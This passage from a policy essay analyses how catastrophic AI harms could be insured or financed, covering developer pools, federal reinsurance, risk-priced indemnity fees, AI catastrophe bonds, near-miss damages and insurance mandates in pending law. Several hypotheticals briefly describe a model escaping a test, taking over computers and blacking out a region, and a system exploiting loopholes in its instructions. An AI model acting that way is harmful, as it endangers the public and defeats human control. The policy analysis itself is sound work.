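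This arrangement probably does more than the other private ones to address the limit problem. If the five developers could pay $400 billion together, the precaution against the $1 trillion harm would save them $4 billion a year, far more than it would save any insurer. But the rivals can press for safety only if they know what the developer is doing. A careful developer might also have to pay $72 billion for harm caused by a reckless competitor it had no power to stop. The proposed formula mostly measures size, so a large developer wouldn't reduce its share by testing its models better.

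The scheme creates little moral hazard if the responsible developer has to spend all its money first. Friedman worries that this requirement could do harm if the developer was close to an important safety discovery, or if a less scrupulous company bought its assets. Rivals could instead start paying above a fixed sum and treat the money as a loan. The scheme also depends on courts holding the responsible developer liable, because otherwise the rivals have nothing to fear.

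### Federal reinsurance on the terrorism model

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurance against terrorism almost disappeared, and Congress offered to share the losses. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the federal government pays part of insurers' claims once the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and losses reach a threshold. Insurers still pay a deductible and a share of the losses above it. The program limits total payouts to $100 billion a year, though Weil notes that Congress could choose a different cap for AI.

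The program has never paid a claim, and it expires at the end of 2027. Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026) reports that the House voted 373–15 in June to extend it through 2034. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 on 28 September, according to Hemenway's *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2026). The bills differ, so at that point Congress still had to agree on one version.

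Suppose an AI version of the program made insurers pay the first $10 billion of a disaster's insured losses and 20% of the rest. If an AI-assisted cyberattack caused $50 billion of insured losses, insurers would pay $18 billion, which they could probably survive, and the government would pay the other $32 billion.

This would weaken the incentive to prevent harm unless the government charged for its share. A precaution that cut the chance of the attack by one percentage point would be worth $500 million a year, but the insurers would save only $180 million of it. The weaker incentive matters less for terrorism, because the owner of an office building can't do much to prevent an attack, while an AI developer has far more control over the risk.

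The trigger would also be harder to apply. If criminals used an AI model for only part of an attack on the power grid, an official would have to decide whether the attack counted as an AI disaster, perhaps under political pressure. The House bill would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it had started reviewing an event, which would help insurers but wouldn't settle what counts as an AI disaster. Reinsurance pays only for losses that insurers have agreed to cover, so it wouldn't help a business whose policy excluded AI losses.

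CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI losses too large and correlated for private insurers, and introduce it in stages. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses that aren't catastrophic, and federal reinsurance for the largest losses. The pool seems to be assigned the wrong losses, because insurers already cover recurring losses of moderate size well. It would be more useful for losses just below the federal layer, as in the nuclear system.

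### A government indemnity priced by risk

A government could charge developers for the whole expected harm, including the part no insurer could pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory program in which developers pay a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. In return, the government would cover the damages if the model causes a disaster.

An agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and surveyed experts would estimate its probability. The developer's fee would be the harm multiplied by the probability, so a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm would mean a fee of $1 billion. A precaution that halved the probability would save the developer $500 million if the experts' estimates reflected it. Because the fee depends on the harm rather than on how much anyone can pay, it solves the limit problem. Trout acknowledges that the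 fee is in effect a tax.

The experts would include people at the AI companies, who know the most but also want low fees. Trout would reward honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common. In simplified form, the reward for an answer is:

Score = ln(share who gave the answer ÷ share that respondents predicted would give it)

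For example, suppose 30% of experts say that a model is dangerous, but the experts predicted, on average, that only 15% would say so. An answer of "dangerous" scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15), or 0.69, and an answer of "safe" scores ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85), or −0.19. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so they can expect the best score by giving their real opinion, as long as most other people are honest. The agency could also ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee, and fine anyone who colluded.

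This method can get experts to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may still be wrong. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of over 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. Disagreement on that scale could change a fee by tens of billions of dollars.

Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Unless the survey also assessed each developer's precautions, this fee would encourage developers to train smaller models without encouraging them to make those models safer. Trout criticizes the old nuclear indemnity fees for a similar flaw, since they depended on a plant's power output and so gave operators no reason to be careful once they had built the plant.

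Trout would spend the fees on safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that several developers support. Under his formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would get (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, so the government would add $12 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. This rewards research that helps the whole industry, though developers could abuse it by secretly funding one another's projects.

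### AI catastrophe bonds

Investors are another source of money for covering these losses. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds that AI developers would issue themselves. A separate company would hold investors' money in safe assets as collateral for a defined disaster, and the developers would pay the interest, called a coupon.

They calculate the coupon from the share of their money that investors expect to lose each year:

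Coupon = expected loss + (expected loss × risk multiple)

The multiple has been about 2 to 5 for past catastrophe bonds. Reti and Weil use 4 to 6 because AI is new and hard to model. With an expected loss of 2%, the coupon would be 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments could support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

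Suppose the developers issue a $400 million bond with a 12% coupon, so investors receive $48 million a year. The bond covers the part of a court award between $1 billion and $1.4 billion. After two years, a court orders one developer to pay $1.25 billion for a cyberattack by its model. The developer pays the first $1 billion and the bond pays the other $250 million. Investors get back their remaining $150 million. Since they received $96 million in coupons, their net loss is $154 million. If the award had been $1 trillion, the bond would have paid its full $400 million, or 0.04% of the award.

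Per dollar of cover, the bond could reward safety more strongly than insurance does. Cutting the expected loss from 2% to 1% would lower the coupon from 12% to 6%. The developers would save $24 million a year, while investors' expected losses would fall by only $4 million. Reti and Weil would use an independent safety index to set each developer's coupon, so the reward depends on the index being accurate. Even $24 million is tiny compared with the $10 billion that the precaution against the $1 trillion harm is worth.

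### Testing the triggers

The article discusses three kinds of trigger. Suppose a model escapes from a test, takes over some computers and blacks out a region for a week:

| Trigger | What releases the money | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Court award | A judgment against the developer | Victims wait for years, and investors can't get their money back in the meantime |
| Measured event | An AI system takes over 10,000 computers | The bond pays nothing if the model needed only 500, or pays in full if it took 10,000 and hurt nobody |
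| Industry total | Losses caused by AI exceed $5 billion | Someone has to decide which losses AI caused, and the responsible developer may bear no more of the cost than the others |

A bond could combine two triggers by setting the money aside after a measured event and paying it out once a court confirms liability. Investors then couldn't withdraw their money before the trial, but victims would still have to wait for the verdict. None of the triggers works as well as wind speed does for hurricanes, because weather stations can measure wind speed within hours and no policyholder can hide it.

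Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market, but a major AI disaster probably would. An investor with $10 million in the bond and $100 million in shares might lose the entire bond investment in the same week that the shares fell by 20%. Investors would want a higher coupon for that risk. AI Frontiers suggests that they could also bet against technology shares, but someone else would have to take the other side of that bet.

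A market crash would weaken the other arrangements too. Insurers hold shares and bonds to pay claims, and rival developers might need to raise money from investors who were trying to sell. The collateral for an AI catastrophe bond should therefore be held in something like short-term government debt.

Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed. It might also mean that investors didn't trust the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

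### AI risk bonds

"AI risk bonds" are a separate proposal for problems with current AI systems, such as sustained false output or a system exploiting loopholes in its instructions. Each developer would issue its own bond. Investors' money would sit in escrow, and if the event defined in the bond happened, some or all of the money would go directly to the victims.

| | AI catastrophe bonds | AI risk bonds |
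|---|---|---|
| Covered events | Rare disasters with very large losses | Harmful behavior by current systems |
| Collateral | Safe assets in a separate company | Investors' money in escrow |
| Coupon | Expected loss plus a multiple, adjusted by a safety index | Whatever return investors demand after seeing auditors' ratings |
| Trigger | A court award, measured event or industry total | An event that each developer defines before the sale |
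| Investor loss | Some or all of the investment | Some or all of the investment |

The proposal includes a mathematical model in which investors choose between a safe asset and the bond, and lose everything if the trigger is met. If the chance of that is *p*, the safe asset returns *r* per dollar and *a* measures how much investors dislike risk, the bond has to return *R*, where:

(1 − *p*) × (1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*)

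If *a* is 1 and the safe asset pays 4%, investors want a return of about 5.9% when *p* is 1% and about 7.8% when *p* is 2%. Safer systems therefore cost less to finance. Better disclosure can also lower the cost by making very bad outcomes seem less likely.

Letting developers write their own triggers is a serious flaw. Victims want a broad trigger but have no say. Investors lose money only when the bond pays out, so a clear and very narrow trigger makes the bond safer for them. Supporters of the idea expect investors to demand a higher return if a trigger is too narrow, but in the model, making the trigger event more extreme lowers *p* and therefore the return. A developer could issue a cheap bond that would almost never pay anyone, and its low return could make the AI look safe.

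### Damages after near misses

Weil has proposed making developers pay for uninsurable harm before it happens. If a developer causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages based on the larger harm. The July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, may be such a case. Weil says it revealed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, the same failures that would lead to the gravest scenarios.

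Suppose a developer's practices create a 0.1% yearly chance of $1 trillion of harm, or $1 billion a year on average. They also create a 10% yearly chance of a near miss that does $20 million of damage. To face the full expected cost of the larger harm, the developer would have to pay $10 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, because 10% of $10 billion is $1 billion.

An insurer with a $1 billion limit would previously have expected to pay about $1 million a year for the catastrophe. If its policy also covered punitive damages, it would now expect to pay about $100 million a year for near misses. A precaution that halved both risks would justify a discount of about $50 million instead of $500,000. This would work only where the law allows insurers to pay punitive damages, and some American states don't allow it. Where insurers can't pay them, the developer would have to, so the damages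 would affect its decisions but not its premium.

Trout makes four objections:

- This would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. In the example, the award is 500 times the actual damage.
- There may be few small accidents that are reliably related to the catastrophe.
- Courts would estimate the risk inconsistently and without much of the relevant information.
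- The signal to developers would be so noisy that good lawyers might be a better investment than safety.

The last objection seems the strongest. The award could be $10 billion if a jury chose a probability of one in 1,000, or $100 million if it chose one in 100,000. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, the events that insurers and regulators most need to learn about. Still, near-miss damages have an important advantage over ordinary damages for a catastrophe, because the courts would still exist to award them and the company would still exist to pay.

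### Surety bonds against catastrophe

A surety bond is a poor way to raise money for a catastrophe because the surety relies on the principal to repay it. Suppose a developer with $100 billion has a $1 billion bond and causes $1 trillion of harm. The surety pays $1 billion, or 0.1% of the harm, and then claims against a bankrupt company. If it recovers 10 cents on the dollar, it loses $900 million. If it had held $1 billion of the developer's cash as collateral, it would have lost nothing, but the victims would have received only money that already belonged to the developer.

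If a developer needed a bond to deploy its model, a surety could prevent the harm by refusing to issue one. The surety would have to judge whether the model was safe, as well as whether the developer had enough money. Judging safety is difficult. METR couldn't produce a failure rate for Anthropic's models even with access to confidential material. Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts about whether insurers can tell safe AI companies from dangerous ones apply to sureties too.

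A surety could refuse a bond without knowing the exact failure rate, for example if the developer hadn't let outside experts try to break its containment. But its own stake gives it little reason to be strict. If the yearly chance of the $1 trillion disaster was 0.5%, the surety would expect to lose $4.5 million a year. At a premium of 1%, it would collect $10 million, so approving the bond would be profitable before expenses. Society would expect to lose $5 billion a year from the same decision.

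A surety's refusal to issue a bond would therefore protect the public only if someone else set the safety standard or the surety cared about more than its own losses. The surety would then be acting as a licensing agency, and the bond would add very little.

### Harm that nobody could repay

Anthropic's filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News. Compensation would be impossible after human extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Trout accepts that governments could not pay the full damages for harm on this scale either.

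Money would also be useless after a collapse that left many survivors. An insurance payment lets a victim buy food, medicine or a new house from people who still have them. If farms, hospitals and banks had stopped working, a $1 trillion policy couldn't restart them, and there might be no court to enforce it. Insurance would become largely irrelevant if AI caused harm on a civilizational scale, according to Bloomberg Law.

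Only arrangements that affect developers before the disaster could help, such as Trout's fee, near-miss damages or a refusal to allow deployment. Few developers could pay a fee based on harm at this scale. If an agency valued each life at $10 million, eight billion deaths would count as $80,000 trillion of harm, and a one-in-a-million chance of that would mean a fee of $80 billion for a single training run. A government that believed the estimate and charged the fee would in effect be banning the model, which it could do more simply by refusing permission to train it.

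## Writing an insurance or bond requirement into law

Few developers would voluntarily buy cover for harm too large for them to pay for, so a government that wants them to have it must require it by law. The law would have to state which companies must hold security (insurance, a bond or other proof that they can pay), which harms it must cover, how much is enough, which forms count, who checks it, and what happens when nobody will provide it.

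### Trout's two mandates

Trout sketches one mandate that he expects to achieve little and another that he would support:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most capable models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones, with exclusions allowed | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
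| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure them | Any insurer, including a pure captive | Insurers with a high financial rating, but no pure captives |
| Expected result | Insurers compete for customers and wait for claims data | Ordinary insurers refuse, so developers form a mutual or the government makes insurers share the risk |

Under the broad mandate, the refund agent's vendor and many similar companies would have to buy policies. Insurers would spread their effort over these small customers. They would also exclude biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure if the law let them, although Trout thinks these are the harms developers have the least incentive to prevent.

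The broad mandate deserves a little more credit than Trout gives it. He judges it by whether it prevents harm, but it would also compensate people injured by vendors that can't pay damages themselves. A state could require small policies from those vendors and, separately, large ones from the leading developers.

### Which companies and which harms

A law can apply to particular models, particular uses or whole companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) favor regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems. They point out that a system's dangers increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A rule based on the computing power used to train the model could therefore go out of date quickly.

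Their argument is about AI regulation in general, but Weil would apply the same approach to insurance. One annual policy would cover everything a developer does. The insurer would reassess the developer if it started a much larger training run, released a model for anyone to download, or found abilities that earlier tests hadn't covered.

The law then needs a test for which companies are large enough to be covered. According to CSIS, a draft federal bill from June 2026 used annual revenue above $500 million. That test would miss a new developer with $5 billion from investors and no revenue, so a legislator might add a second test based on computing expenditure. If the threshold is too low, small firms with harmless products will buy policies just to obtain the certificate.

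The law should also name the harms that must be covered and ban exclusions for them. Even then, liability insurance pays only if the developer is liable, so a $2 billion policy could pay nothing because the victims lost in court. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who is responsible for a rogue agent or how careful developers have to be.

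Trout would therefore combine the mandate with strict liability. He also suggests making the developer alone liable, as nuclear law does with reactor operators. Insurers could then put their limited capital behind one policy, instead of selling separate ones to the developer, the vendor and the retailer. The drawback is that a retailer that used the model recklessly would owe its victims nothing.

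Under a negligence rule, a single insurer covering every developer might not want safety standards to rise. Courts often judge whether a company took enough care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If the insurer paid for research that led most developers to adopt a new safeguard, any customer without it would become easier to sue. Trout expects such an insurer to bring careless developers up to the usual standard, but not necessarily to raise it.

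### How much security

A low policy limit gives the insurer little reason to help prevent a large disaster. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of a full-limit loss by one percentage point would save the insurer an average of $1 million a year on a $100 million policy and $20 million a year on a $2 billion policy.

Companies may be unable to buy cover with a high limit. Trout thinks ordinary insurers would probably stop offering cover much above $500 million. A legislator who required $2 billion would need a plan for where the rest would come from.

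A fixed amount, like the $5 million California requires for driverless cars, is simple but can become too small as a company grows. Trout suggests that if a mandate included smaller developers, the amount could depend on their activity. For example, a law might require $200 million of cover from a developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing and $2 billion from one that spends $10 billion. The law should also state whether a developer has to replace cover that a claim uses up. Otherwise, a $1.5 billion claim in March could leave the larger developer with only $500 million of cover for the rest of the year.

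### How rich developers could avoid scrutiny

California lets makers of driverless cars choose between insurance, a bond and self-insurance. If an AI law offered the same choice, a developer with $100 billion could meet a $2 billion requirement through self-insurance by submitting its accounts. A bond at 1% would cost it $20 million a year, and insurance at 6% of the limit, the low end of Trout's estimate for catastrophe cover, would cost $120 million.

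With the cheaper options, a developer would also avoid an insurer's questions about its models, because a surety mainly needs to know that the developer can repay it. A pure captive has much the same effect. Trout expects the largest AI companies, such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft, to use captives if the law allows them. Smaller developers would then face most of the outside scrutiny, and they might struggle to find cover in a market without the biggest customers.

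A law can reasonably let companies cover losses with their own money instead of insurance. Victims could collect $2 billion from a company with $100 billion about as reliably as from an insurer, and the company already has a strong incentive to avoid losses it would have to pay itself. But without an insurer, the public loses a check on managers who underestimate the danger. The law could address this by requiring the same outside safety assessment of every company, insured or not.

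The security itself also needs checking. Trout would accept only insurers rated at least A by AM Best. Without such a rule, a weak insurer could win customers by charging too little and then fail when a large claim arrives.

### Insurers or licensed verifiers

Organizations other than insurers could also assess safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorize competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Ball argues that a central government regulator would probably adapt too slowly. Fathom, a nonprofit where he was a fellow, turned the idea into model legislation, which calls these bodies independent verification organizations.

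Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. The government could revoke the licenses of lax verifiers, but it would need expertise to recognize them, and with that expertise it would have less reason to outsource verification.

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, without protecting them from lawsuits. The insurer could assess the developer itself or hire a specialist. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary conduct rules. He thinks it could do this without judging whether a model is safe. This slightly understates the government's job, because someone still has to decide which harms matter and how much cover they require.

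Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. The insurers wanted honest results because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but he argues that this arrangement still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt. With advanced AI, much of the danger falls on people who never bought the product.

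CSIS answers that the government would license verifiers, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would ban verifiers' staff from working for the companies they verify or owning shares in them. It adds that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at stake. Fathom funded the CSIS paper, so the paper isn't a neutral assessment of Fathom's idea.

The point about insurers is convincing, but the staff rules don't address Weil's main objection, because a verifier can depend on a developer's fees without owning any of its shares. Anthropic's draft federal bill has the same weakness. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator could still expect to lose the client after a bad report. A regulator could solve this by assigning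 evaluators and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

Insurance doesn't completely remove the conflict either, since developers also choose and pay their insurers. A lax insurer might collect premiums for years before a large claim. Weil accepts that for the most extreme disasters, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect.

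A government could combine the two approaches by letting insurers hire licensed verifiers. It should be careful about also protecting certified developers from lawsuits. If certification protected a developer from $50 million a year in expected damages for misuse, its insurer would no longer have to pay those damages and would have no reason to charge more for weak safeguards against misuse.

### When insurers refuse or cancel

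A strict insurance mandate bans any activity that nobody will insure. CSIS compares this to 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload and Iran's exports fell sharply. If an AI law required $2 billion of cover and insurers offered at most $500 million, every developer it applied to would have to stop.

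Trout writes that halting AI development because insurance is unavailable would be a "pyrrhic victory". Weil replies that it is "the system working" when a company has to slow down or change direction because it can't afford the premium for its practices.

Weil's reply is right when the price reflects the danger. Suppose insurers charge four developers $100 million a year each but want $600 million from a fifth, which won't let anyone test its containment. The fifth developer should probably allow the tests or wait. An insurer also does something useful when it turns away the refund agent's vendor because the vendor keeps no logs.

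If insurers can't raise enough capital and so refuse all five developers, the refusals are much weaker evidence about whether any one of them is dangerous. A government might still want to stop the developers, but it should decide that openly and on evidence about the risk.

To avoid an accidental ban, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they didn't. In such an association, insurers must jointly cover risks that the ordinary market won't. He expects it to charge more than a mutual, which returns its surplus to members, so developers would have a reason to form the mutual. The association would need the power to impose conditions or reject a reckless applicant, or it could end up insuring the companies it should most refuse.

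The law needs separate rules for when an insurer cancels a policy. If an insurer cancels a developer's policy after finding weak containment, an immediate shutdown could leave thousands of businesses without AI agents they depend on, but without any consequences the developer could carry on uninsured. The law could require the insurer to give the regulator 60 days' notice and ban the developer from releasing new models in the meantime. The regulator could order a faster shutdown if the danger was urgent.

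That order would work only if the developer could obey it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down. The old policy or bond should also keep covering harm that happened before it ended, because victims may not sue until years later.

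### Whether reporting rules would do more

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that making liability stricter and leaving insurers to manage the consequences won't make many kinds of AI system safer. They want governments to start with mandatory reporting. They praise California's S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. The law limits fines to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so it relies much more on disclosure than on punishment.

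They make a stronger case against relying on insurance than for detailed safety rules. They accept that regulators would share many of insurers' problems in choosing safeguards and preventing catastrophes. But reporting would at least help both groups learn which safeguards work.

Trout also replies that a government agency would struggle to assess AI risks because most of the expertise is in the industry. He adds that even a crude premium could discourage companies from deploying AI too widely. If the refund agent's vendor paid a premium of 15 cents per conversation but earned only 10 cents from each extra one, it would stop adding conversations. But the premium would give the vendor no reason to make the agent safer, and it would discourage a careful vendor as much as a careless one.

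These replies show that insurance could help, but not that it could replace public rules. A government can require a safeguard even from a company that has $100 billion and doesn't need an insurer. Incident reporting would also complement insurance by providing some of the claims data that insurers lack. CSIS, which is much more optimistic about insurance than Schwarcz and Wolff, also recommends compulsory reporting of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure.

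### Lobbying and public regulation

If the law required developers to buy insurance, their insurers could save money by persuading legislators and courts to limit liability. Trout argues that this is not a major worry because lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, courts tend to award more when a defendant is insured, and a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little evidence that insurers had much influence.

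The larger awards are not very reassuring, since they give insurers more reason to lobby. The study is better evidence, but AI developers would probably lobby alongside their insurers. Insurers can also push for stricter rules when those would reduce claims, as Trout notes they did for compulsory airbags.

Trout gives more weight to the concern that private regulation would displace public regulation. If insurers seemed to have AI under control, a government might never hire its own experts. CSIS acknowledges that insurers aren't accountable to voters and don't have to consider the public interest, but argues that legislation often arrives too late or not at all. It also argues that insurers already regulate AI by withdrawing coverage. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage.

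Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined other organizations in urging Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter wasn't about insurers, but a mutual insurer owned by AI developers would raise the same concern about companies setting their own standards. A mandate could reduce this risk by giving the regulator access to insurers' assessments and stating that insured developers must still obey safety rules.

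### The law in December 2026

California's rules for driverless cars already require insurance, a bond or self-insurance. The main American proposals for developers of advanced AI do other things:

| Kind of rule | Example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing and liability | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress |
| Licensing of models | MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress |
| Outside verification | FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress, in a revised version |
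| Voluntary verification | Connecticut's pilot program | Enacted, starting in July 2027 |
| Reporting | California's S.B. 53 | In force |
| Protection from liability | Illinois SB 3444 | In committee at its last recorded action, in February 2026 |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three congressional proposals and mentions no duty to hold insurance or a bond. The comparison is short and could have omitted a minor clause, but Weil writes that adding insurance to the original FRONTIER Act would take an amendment, which suggests that the Act did not require it.

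The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), Senator Marsha Blackburn's March draft would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, which might let the retailer recover more than $120,000 from its vendor. Bills like these give companies more reason to insure, but they don't help victims of a company that has no money.

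Verification rules don't provide money for victims either. The White House has given developers of the most capable models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors can warn of danger but don't promise to pay for damage. Connecticut's certificates will count as evidence in lawsuits. Ohio's pending bill would go further by presuming that a verified company isn't liable unless there is clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier.

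A liability shield could make insurance almost irrelevant. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Such a developer would owe nothing for harm caused by mere carelessness, so its insurer would have nothing to pay. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability, but that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Congress in September not to grant such exemptions.

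States may remain free to require insurance themselves, because none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have imposed a three-year override of state laws on how companies build AI models.

The European Parliament called in 2020 for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission left this requirement out of its 2022 AI liability proposal, which it later withdrew. The EU's new directive on defective products makes firms liable but does not require them to carry insurance. Britain's compulsory motor insurance already extends to self-driving cars, but its current consultation on product liability is about whether to treat software and AI systems as products.
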